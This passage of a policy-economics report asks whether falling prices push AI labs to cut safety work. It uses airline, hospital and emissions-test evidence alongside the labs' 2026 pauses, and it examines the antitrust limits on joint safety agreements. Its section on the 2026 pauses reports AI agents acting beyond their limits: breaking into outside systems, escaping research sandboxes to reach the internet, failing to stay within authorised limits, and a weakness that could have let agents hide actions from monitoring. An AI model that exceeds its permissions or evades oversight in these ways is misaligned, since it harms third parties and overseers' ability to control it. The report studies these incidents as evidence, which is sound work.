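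One possible reason is that managers who are close to a target look for small savings to reach it. Rose measured how profitable an airline was and Madsen measured how far it was from its goal, so both could be right. A newly listed lab that is slightly short of its quarterly forecast might then be more tempted to trim safety work than one whose investors expect huge losses.

### What happened after fare deregulation?

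Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, controlled U.S. airline fares and routes. In a separate review, Rose describes the fear that American jets had been so safe because the board protected airlines from price competition. If so, accidents should have increased once airlines could undercut each other.

Rose (1990) found no increase in airline accident risk after deregulation. Accident rates fell by about 7% a year over the three decades she studied. Margins were thin after deregulation, averaging 2.3% at the largest airlines, 1.9% at medium-sized ones and −0.8% at small ones between 1981 and 1986.

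This result is compatible with Rose's finding on profits. If price competition had lowered every airline's margin by five points, her main estimate would imply about 5% more accidents. Better aircraft, training and air traffic control would have offset that within a year, and a one-off change of 5% would be very hard to detect among so few accidents. Her estimate also relies on differences between airlines in the same year, so it's weak evidence about what happens when every airline's margin falls together.

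Protected fares didn't guarantee extra money for safety either. Economists argued that when airlines couldn't compete on price, they competed on service instead, for example by adding flights, which used up some of what passengers paid. A rule that kept AI prices high could similarly leave less for safety than expected if labs spent the extra revenue on faster responses or bigger models.

The FAA also kept setting and enforcing safety standards after deregulation, so even an airline that was losing money couldn't lawfully fall below them. Rose doesn't treat her findings as a case for or against deregulation, because that would depend on how much deregulation changed profits and whether airlines had previously been spending too much or too little on safety. The airline record shows that accident rates can fall under price competition when a regulator enforces minimum standards, but not what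 would have happened without those standards.

### Two experiments with hospital competition

England has twice encouraged its public hospitals to compete, under different price rules each time. Taxes fund the National Health Service (NHS), so patients don't pay for their treatment. From 1991 to 1997, local health authorities bought care on patients' behalf and negotiated prices with hospitals. According to *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011), the authorities had little information about the quality of that care. Death rates after heart attacks, for example, became public only in 1999.

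*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) compared heart-attack death rates from 1991 to 1999 at hospitals with more and fewer rivals within a 30-minute drive. Hospitals in competitive areas had higher death rates, and the gap was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition most strongly. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outweighed the gains from better medical technology. In the 2008 journal version, Propper and colleagues report that competition also shortened waiting times. They conclude that hospitals, competing mainly on price, had cut quality that nobody measured in order to improve waiting times, which buyers could see.

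The timing makes permanent differences between city and country hospitals a less likely explanation. But heart-attack patients are emergencies and rarely choose their hospital. Propper and colleagues accept that hospitals might have neglected these patients while improving care for those who could go elsewhere, in which case overall quality could have risen.

By 2006, in the second experiment, the government was paying hospitals a fixed price for almost every treatment, and patients who needed planned care could choose between several hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. It measured competition with a concentration index, which is high when a few hospitals treat most of an area's patients. It calculated the index from patients' predicted choices, based on distance and similar factors, so that a hospital's quality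 wouldn't affect its own score.

After the reform, the death rate among heart-attack patients in hospital was 2.46% lower in a market that was 10% less concentrated. The average rate was 13.2%, so the difference is about a third of a percentage point, or roughly one fewer death a year at a typical hospital. Deaths from other causes also fell, though by less, and hospitals in competitive areas didn't spend more. When Gaynor and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, they found no effect.

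### Why did competition have opposite effects?

When health authorities could compare hospitals' prices but not their death rates, a hospital that saved £100 per patient on nursing could lower its price by £100 and win the contract. When prices are fixed, a hospital can attract patients only by offering something they or their doctors value, and it gains from each additional patient if the price exceeds the cost of treating them.

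Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year at a cost of £4,000 each, and better nursing would add £100 per patient. It would attract 150 extra patients if there were a rival nearby to take them from, but only 50 if there weren't.

| Effect of better nursing on yearly profit | Rival nearby | No rival nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of £5,000 | +£35,000 | −£55,000 |
| Fixed price of £3,900 | −£130,000 | −£110,000 |

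At a price of £5,000 per patient, better nursing is profitable only if the hospital has a rival, so competition improves quality. At £3,900, the hospital loses money on every patient, and a rival makes better nursing even less attractive because the improvement would then bring in more patients.

Something like the second case may have happened in England. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) examined the same reform using patients who could choose their hospital. After hip replacements, the share of patients who had to return as emergencies within 28 days rose by about 0.57 percentage points at a hospital with the average number of rivals, compared with one that had none. The average before the reform was 5.72%. After knee replacements, the rise was 0.30 points from an average of 1.9%. It found no effect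 for heart bypass operations.

Moscelli and colleagues think the likely reason is that the fixed price was further below cost for hips and knees than for bypasses, but they base this on rough calculations. They also found that deaths after heart attacks and emergency hip fractures fell, so hospitals may have moved effort from planned operations to emergencies. Their results support Gaynor and colleagues on heart attacks but not the broader claim that competition improved hospitals overall.

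In *Healthcare competition saves lives*, Propper concluded from the two English periods that competition helps when prices are fixed but not when hospitals bargain over price and quality. The hip and knee results suggest that the level of the fixed price matters too. Competition can also improve hospital quality when the market sets prices, as it did in an American study that Gaynor and colleagues cite.

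The English findings remain disputed. Bevan and Skellern point out that a national heart disease programme was reducing deaths at the same time. When Gaynor and colleagues tried to account for the programme, their estimate of competition's benefit grew, because the programme's main improvement had mostly reached rural areas, where there was less competition. Bevan and Skellern also found no significant relation between a hospital's death rate and its patients' own reports of how well hernia and hip operations had worked. They think the safest conclusion is that patient choice did no harm to other hospital services. The Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) rejected the UK competition authority's claim that its own research on patient harm was further evidence that competition benefits patients.

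### When the customer wants a lenient service

Hospital patients suffer from poor care themselves, whereas drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests and other people breathe the exhaust. In 2013 Victor Bennett and three colleagues published a study of 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. Stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

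A high pass rate doesn't prove that a station cheated, and stations don't choose their locations at random, so some of the pattern could reflect differences between areas or cars. But stations lose customers after failing their cars, which shows how competition could reward leniency. Bennett and colleagues argue that the problem is worst when rules restrict price competition, because leniency is then one of the few ways a station can attract customers.

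When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever customers can see and want. Hospital patients wanted better care, so competition under fixed prices could improve it, but drivers wanted to pass the test. If a rule kept AI prices equal, labs would have more reason to compete on quality, and some customers would consider a model that refuses fewer requests a better product.

### Competition that filled the shelves

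Competition can also improve quality while pushing prices down. In 2011 the economist David Matsa used records from the US Consumer Price Index to measure how often supermarkets ran out of products. Stores with more competition ran out less often, and the arrival of Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third. Because Walmart is known for its low prices, its rivals' margins were probably under pressure while they improved their service.

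Empty shelves are not a safety problem, and local conditions could explain part of the result because Walmart chose where to open its stores. The case is still useful because customers could respond easily. They noticed a shortage immediately, bore the inconvenience themselves and could shop elsewhere the next week.

In a companion study, Matsa found that supermarkets that took on heavy debt ran out of products more often. He concluded that they were letting quality decline to save cash for debt payments. Competition and financial strain therefore had opposite effects on quality in the same industry. A price war brings both, and a lab's response may depend on whether it worries more about losing customers or running out of money.

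### Which conditions do AI labs meet?

The price rule alone doesn't explain these results. Free prices were associated with better service in supermarkets but worse heart-attack care in hospitals. Fixed or restricted prices were associated with fewer deaths in one case and dirtier cars in another.

| Case | Could buyers see the quality? | Could prices fall freely? | Who bore the harm? | Was there an enforced minimum? | What happened? |
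|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines after 1978 | Crashes, but not maintenance | Yes | Mainly passengers and crew | Yes | No rise in accident risk |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times, but not death rates | Yes | Patients | Little outside oversight of quality | More heart-attack deaths, shorter waits |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | No | Patients | Inspections and targets | Fewer heart-attack deaths, more readmissions after hip and knee surgery |
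| Emissions tests | Yes, and they wanted leniency | Only partly | The public | Yes, but competing stations applied it | More lenient tests |
| US supermarkets | Yes, at once | Yes | Shoppers | Not for stock levels | Fewer shortages |

AI labs face different conditions for different harms. When customers notice a harm and suffer it themselves, as with deleted files, conditions are close to those in the supermarket case, and competition will probably reduce the harm even if prices keep falling.

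The English hospital market of the 1990s is the nearest comparison for AI failures that customers can't easily see. AI labs' prices are free to fall, and labs might improve what buyers can measure, such as speed, and neglect the rest. Their incentive to do so could be stronger than the hospitals' was, because those hospitals couldn't keep any surplus they earned.

Misuse is more like emissions testing, because the customer wants leniency and strangers bear the harm. Outside safety evaluators could face the same problem if labs could choose and pay them. A strict evaluator might lose business to a lenient one, as the strict testing stations did.

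The hospital studies also suggest checking whether a lab makes money on each extra customer. Customers who pay Anthropic by the token are usually very profitable, which gives the company a strong reason to improve the qualities those customers notice. Heavy users on flat-rate subscriptions may be more like the hip patients, in which case a lab would have less reason to improve quality to attract them and might even prefer that some of them leave.

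AI labs most clearly fail to meet the condition of an enforced minimum safety standard, because they face nothing as detailed as the FAA's rules and inspections. This is the main reason not to take too much comfort from airline deregulation.

### Rare and very large harms

All of these researchers studied harms that happen often enough to count. Even so, Rose's sample had only about 980 accidents in 30 years, about 120 of them fatal, and her main estimate was imprecise. Having an even chance of detecting a 7% difference in accident rates between two equal groups of airlines would take about 1,300 accidents in each group. No comparable count exists for AI systems escaping human control or helping someone cause a pandemic. Competition could double the risk of such an event, and the increase would not show up in the data until the event happened.

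Regular accidents also help an industry correct its mistakes. Investigators examine each plane crash, insurers adjust their premiums, and other airlines can fix the same fault before it causes another crash. The airline whose plane crashed bears much of the cost. But a large enough AI disaster would cost far more than the responsible lab could pay and might leave little chance to learn from it.

Studying how well a lab prevents common AI failures would probably give only weak evidence about whether it prevents rare ones. Researchers who used heart-attack deaths to judge whole hospitals similarly assumed that good results in one area meant good results in others. Moscelli and colleagues found that a hospital's results for emergency patients were only weakly related to its results for planned operations. Even within one speciality, a hospital's quality in hip replacements had little relation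 to its quality in knee replacements. Preventing a model from wrongly deleting files and preventing it from deceiving its developers probably have less in common than those two operations do.

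## Have AI labs cut safety work under competitive pressure?

Several AI labs loosened their safety promises in 2025 and early 2026. Later in 2026, when their prices were falling, OpenAI and Anthropic put more time and people into security. The labs' record of promises, policy changes and pauses doesn't show whether any of them has cut its safety budget, mainly because no major lab appears to publish one.

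### What the labs disclose

Anthropic has probably disclosed more than any other lab, but it has not disclosed its total spending on safety. Its prospectus gives its computing costs and a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, according to thezvi. The closest figure to a safety budget is still the company's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of July, which is too short a period to show a trend. OpenAI has delayed its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so investors may wait some time for comparable accounts.

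Even with regular spending figures, people could disagree about whether a lab had cut safety. Suppose a lab's research computing bill grows from $2 billion to $8 billion a year while the share going to safety falls from 10% to 6%. Its safety spending more than doubles, from $200 million to $480 million, but its other research computing spending more than quadruples. Growth like this is realistic, since Anthropic's total computing costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. If safety gets much harder as AI systems improve, as in some of the race models, this lab could spend more on safety every year and still fall behind what is needed.

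A safety budget would also leave out the revenue a lab gives up for safety. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of these customers may have broken a commercial term without endangering anyone, but the company keeps earning money from all of them while it investigates, so stricter enforcement would reduce its revenue.

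Lower prices make it cheaper for a lab to ban customers for safety reasons. If a customer pays $100 for use that costs $15 to serve, the lab loses $85 by banning that customer. If the price of the same use drops to $60, the lab loses $45.

### Why headcounts, papers and grades are poor substitutes

Headcounts leave out computing power, which is a much bigger expense than salaries. Suppose a lab moves 150 engineers to safety work for six months, and each costs it $1 million a year. Their time costs $75 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. A lab could double its safety staff, halve the computing power they get, and look more careful if judged by headcount. Job titles are also unreliable, because one lab may count as safety work what another counts as product work.

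It is even harder to estimate safety spending from published papers. One paper may take two people a month, while another may need thousands of chips. A lab may also keep its results secret to protect its security or its lead, and engineers who fix a security flaw in the company's network usually don't write a paper about it. In October 2026, critics questioned OpenAI's commitment to monitorability (keeping a model's behaviour open to inspection). The company pointed to its publications and said it invests "significant resources" in the subject, but gave no amount, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

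The best-known outside measure is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They relied on public data and the companies' own answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

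These grades measure policies and openness more than spending. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so a low grade for any of them could partly reflect the missing response. The evaluators also considered factors such as military contracts, which have little to do with how much a lab spends on testing. Meta rose two places in the ranking even though the evaluators found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

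### The promises that labs loosened

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety spending of any AI lab. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share.

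This is the clearest public case of a lab giving safety work less than it had promised. But it happened two years before the price war of 2026, and OpenAI seems to have put its own products and other research ahead of the team. The promised computing power would also have become a smaller share of the lab's total as that total grew. If the total grows tenfold, 20% of the old total is only 2% of the new one.

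In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

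That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true. A week of automated tests can use more computing power and cost more than months of manual work, but a shorter test leaves people less time to notice problems they weren't looking for.

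More time might not have helped much with the failures of 2026. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as its models later showed. The company has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the central promise of its original 2023 policy, which was to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the revised policy, it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Anthropic can therefore keep going if it thinks rivals are close behind, which is when competitive pressure is strongest.

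The change fits the race models, in which a lab that slows down alone usually loses. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that they could have avoided this by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Both explanations concern the race to build the best model more than the price of tokens.

Clauses like these can also interact. Suppose a third lab releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards and takes the lead. OpenAI's 2025 clause would let it relax its own requirements, and Anthropic's would release it from its promise to delay, even if both would have preferred strict rules for everyone. Min (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reports that the institute's evaluators similarly feared that weaker limits at the leading labs would press other companies to lower their standards.

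A lab can loosen its policy to allow itself to proceed without safeguards and still spend more on them than before. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the year OpenAI added its clause. Several labs also added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most of these measures were voluntary, so labs can easily reverse them.

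### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day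 pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions probably cost OpenAI a lot. Its research and development spending averaged about $0.6 billion every 11 days in 2025, and that figure has probably grown since. But the pause covered only some of that work, and OpenAI could use idle chips to test its defences or serve customers. It also kept selling its existing models and released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, during the pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more than the pause, since labs can charge a premium for a new flagship model.

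Anthropic also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training after finding that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs its agents (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Separately, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft.

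Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, about 3% of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy teams. It also gave security and safeguard work to some of the researchers who train its models, and paused development of new product features. The move may be temporary, because ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the engineers as seconded and Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet "exit criteria" on security.

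It isn't clear how much of the 150 engineers' work counts as safety spending. Protecting a model from theft can keep it away from criminals, but it also protects a very expensive asset. Business customers ask for reliability and privacy. Keeping Claude running at busy times does little for outsiders, though stopping an agent from attacking a stranger's computer may do a great deal for them. Without a breakdown of the work, we can conclude that Anthropic gave up some product development, but not that it did more of the work that customers are unwilling to pay for.

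Anthropic announced the move on August 31, together with its response to the incidents, but it had started moving engineers in April, according to Fortune (2026). The break-ins can't have prompted those first moves. The first break-in happened that month, but Anthropic only began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. A more likely reason is Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic released it in early April only to a few trusted organisations. That restricted release is also evidence that labs don't always put sales first.

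The incidents suggest that both labs had previously spent too little on containing their agents, or had spent the money badly. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. None of this shows that OpenAI had cut its spending, since its agents' capabilities may have improved faster than its defences.

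It's also unclear whether the extra effort lasted. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI denies the accusation and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The dispute may discourage other staff from raising concerns, as the three researchers fear, but it is weak evidence about the budget.

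### Why the timing doesn't reveal the effect of price

Prices were only one of several things that changed during 2026.

| 2026 | Safety decisions | Prices | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | Before the summer cuts | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
| April | Anthropic starts moving engineers to security | Before the summer cuts | Mythos's hacking abilities |
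| August | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some training | Both labs are cutting prices | Fallout from the hacking incidents |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Further cuts | Another OpenAI incident, Anthropic's planned listing |
| October | OpenAI resumes training | Lower prices stay in place | A federal demand for information from Anthropic |

Anthropic loosened its promise before the price cuts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training during them. The labs probably slowed down because their own agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the timing is not good evidence that lower prices make labs more careful. They might have reacted more strongly, or less, if prices had stayed high.

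In response to the incidents, members of Congress also questioned Anthropic, and in October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information about the safety and security of the company's products. A lab that expects investigators to read its records has a reason to spend more on security, whatever it charges for tokens.

A planned share sale can raise or lower safety spending, because managers may want to show investors a profit but also want to avoid a scandal just before the sale. Anthropic's new shareholders will have limited power to demand cuts, because its founders will keep 50.1% of the votes. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

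Going public affects what a company says about safety as well as what it does. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus because it wants to look like a normal business to investors. In its August statement, the company was addressing people worried about runaway agents and had an incentive to emphasize that willingness, so neither document is a neutral guide to its spending on safety.

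The price cuts also weren't much of a test of how labs behave when margins are thin, because Anthropic still earned far more from its customers than it cost to serve them, and OpenAI still had investors willing to cover its losses. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence against the claim that any price cut soon reduces safety work, but they don't show what a lab would do if it were running out of money.

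Customers may also have influenced the labs. In the days after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts, according to Axios. That suggests some people reward a lab for turning down business on principle. But the refusal was widely reported, while a cut to alignment research could go unnoticed outside the company.

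### What data would separate the effects?

The most useful data would be quarterly safety spending at several labs, defined the same way before and after a change in prices. The figures would have to separate research, testing before release, monitoring and security, and cover computing power as well as cash and staff time. Anthropic could start by publishing its July figure, the share of research computing going to safety, for every week of 2026. This would show whether the share changed after the September price cuts.

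Researchers would also need a price change that hit some labs harder than others for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose lab A earns 60% of its revenue from small models and lab B earns 10%. A cheap open model then forces both to halve the price of their small models, and they sell as much as before. Lab A loses 30% of its revenue and lab B loses 5%. In the same quarter, a hacking incident elsewhere in the industry frightens both labs, and lab A raises its safety spending by 10% while lab B raises it by 30%.

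Both labs now spend more on safety, but lab A's spending rose by 20 percentage points less than lab B's. If the two labs would otherwise have reacted to the incident in the same way, the most likely reason is that lab A lost more revenue. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this difference and suggest that the price cut did no harm. The price change in this example is plausible, because open models compete most with the labs' cheaper products.

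The weak point is the assumption that the labs would otherwise have behaved alike. Rose could compare 35 airlines over three decades, but only a handful of labs build the most capable AI models. These labs also have different investors, customers and histories of accidents. A change of chief executive at one lab could affect its safety work more than a 25-point difference in lost revenue.

Internal records could help where there are too few figures. If a safety team asked for 1,000 chips and got 400, the managers' reason would be more informative than the lab's total budget. The managers might have sent the other 600 chips to paying customers, to the next training run, or to another safety team with a better proposal. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps obtain such records through its demand to Anthropic, but agencies usually keep company documents confidential during an investigation.

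## May competing labs agree to protect safety spending?

A lab that does more safety work than its rivals may lose customers to them or fall behind in the race for the next model. If every lab promised to do the same work, none would be at a disadvantage for doing it. The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. They can warn each other about an attack with little legal risk, but executives who agreed on a minimum price could go to prison.

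### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A lab that decides on its own to pause training doesn't violate it, and neither do two labs that independently pause in the same week.

American courts condemn price fixing automatically, or per se. They normally treat agreements to divide up customers or limit output the same way.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The firms can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

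The choice between these tests often decides the case, so an agreement's terms matter greatly. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The table sorts five possible agreements by predicted legal risk, since no court appears to have ruled on any of them for AI.

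| Agreement between labs | Likely treatment in the US | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on attacks and dangerous behaviour | Rule of reason, usually lawful | The data could reveal prices or release plans |
| Common safety tests | Rule of reason, usually lawful | The tests could shut out small labs or become a ceiling |
| A minimum safety budget | Uncertain, probably rule of reason | It could limit spending on better models |
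| A joint delay | Possibly illegal per se | It limits output |
| A shared price floor | Illegal per se | It is price fixing |

### A price floor to pay for safety

The careful lab in the earlier example had costs of $4.80 a unit, and its rival charged $4.20. The two labs could solve the careful lab's problem by agreeing to charge at least $4.80. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers two such agreements. Labs might agree on a minimum price for their safest models, or they might promise not to undercut each other so that all of them can afford safety research. He warns that courts could treat either as price fixing, however good the intentions. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that it would have been a legal error even to consider the claimed benefits of price fixing.

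The U.S. Supreme Court rejected safety as a defense for limiting price competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society said that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the court held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and that firms can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

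Twelve years later the court took the same position in a case against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend people too poor to hire their own. The lawyers refused new cases until their fees rose, and argued that better pay would mean a better defence. The court found their boycott illegal per se.

In the engineers' case, the court assumed that buyers with a free choice will consider safety as well as price. That assumption is weaker for AI, because many of the people at risk never buy a model. But a price floor would be a poor remedy even if legal, since the labs could spend the extra money on anything. Customers who win a price-fixing suit can recover three times their loss. If they overpaid by $1.2 billion a year, as in the example, one year of the agreement could cost the labs $3.6 billion, or six years of the careful lab's fixed safety budget.

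*Professional Engineers* also limits how labs could defend other agreements. Under the rule of reason, labs could argue that a common test benefits competition by helping buyers compare models. Protecting strangers from a bioweapon is harder to present as a benefit to competition. One of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits like that one against harm to competition.

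European law leaves somewhat more room for such agreements. Article 101(3) of the EU treaty permits a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, some benefits to wider society count if the product's buyers largely share in them. Reducing the risk of a pandemic would presumably qualify, if the labs could show that their agreement did so.

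### When rivals agree not to do better

Competitors can also agree to keep quality down. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about diesel exhaust. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies discussed tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. They reached an understanding that none of them would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

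The case was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on companies holding back technical development, without fixing prices or dividing up customers. The Commission treated the understanding as harmful by its nature, so it didn't have to measure the extra pollution. The case is good evidence that rivals will cooperate to avoid expensive improvements, but it doesn't show how much dirtier the air became. In 1969, the US Justice Department had similarly accused American car makers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

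As with misuse of AI, most of the harm fell on people who weren't customers. A common AI safety test could become the same kind of deal if labs also agreed not to go beyond it or advertise doing so. A minimum that any lab may exceed is legally much safer and leaves labs a reason to compete on safety.

### Sharing threat data and tests

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, customers or strategy, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted such sharing from antitrust law.

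Labs could share many things in the same way, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard or an account of how an agent escaped from its sandbox. When one lab tells another about an escape, the technical details are enough to fix the flaw. If it also says that it will now release the affected model in March instead of January, the other lab learns that it can delay its own release or keep its prices up.

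Joint testing raises the same difficulty. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. Access to an unreleased model would show a competitor what the lab planned to release. An independent tester could avoid this by examining both labs' models and telling each lab only its own results.

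Many joint tests would also fall under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to judge joint research and testing under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the authorities in advance, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times as much. The act does not cover most exchanges of information about prices and costs, or agreements that restrict sales or divide up a market.

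Labs that share safety tests could spend less on safety without making anyone less safe. If two labs each spend $50 million on nearly the same set of tests, and one shared set would cost $60 million, sharing saves $40 million. Under an agreement that protected the size of safety budgets, that saving would count as a loss.

### A minimum safety budget

Suppose several labs each promise to spend at least 10% of their research computing on safety. A lab that spends $8 billion a year on research computing, 6% of it on safety, would have to put another $320 million toward safety. It could buy more computing power, but if none were available, it would have to cut its other research by about 4%.

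A plaintiff could describe a promise to spend at least 10% of a research computing budget on safety as an agreement to spend no more than 90% on making better models, which looks like a limit on competition. A promise to spend at least $800 million on safety would avoid this problem, because each lab could spend as much as it liked on everything else. But a fixed sum could keep small labs out, because $800 million would be 80% of the budget of a lab that spent $1 billion on research computing.

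If the labs agreed on a target for safety spending, each would have to check that the others met it, but competitors shouldn't share their costs. They could hire an accountant who reported only whether each lab had met the target. They would also need a common definition of safety work, or a lab could meet the target by relabeling some of its product research as safety work. A list of tests that every lab must run would be easier to verify than a spending target.

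A court would probably judge an agreement on minimum safety budgets under the rule of reason, though this is an inference from other kinds of agreement. The labs would most naturally argue that competition pushes safety budgets down, but that is close to the argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). They would do better to argue that customers want reliable models and that a common minimum helps the labs supply them.

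### A joint delay

In the race models, labs can do better by slowing down together, while a lab that slows down alone usually loses. A joint delay is therefore more useful in theory than one lab's promise, but it also carries much more legal risk.

Felstead works through four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

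1. Each lab decides for itself whether to pause. Without an agreement, there is little antitrust risk.
2. The labs sign a contract to pause whenever any of their models fails. A court could well treat this as limiting output, which is normally illegal per se.
3. Each lab makes a separate contract with the same outside auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. This could have the same effect as a joint contract, but independent tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
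4. A law requires the pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

The U.S. Supreme Court has occasionally applied the rule of reason to limits on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it did so for a cap on televised college football games, because teams must agree on some things in order to play. Labs might argue that safe AI also depends on joint limits. The comparison is weak, since labs already sell models without such an agreement, and the NCAA lost its case even under the rule of reason.

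### The request for a waiver

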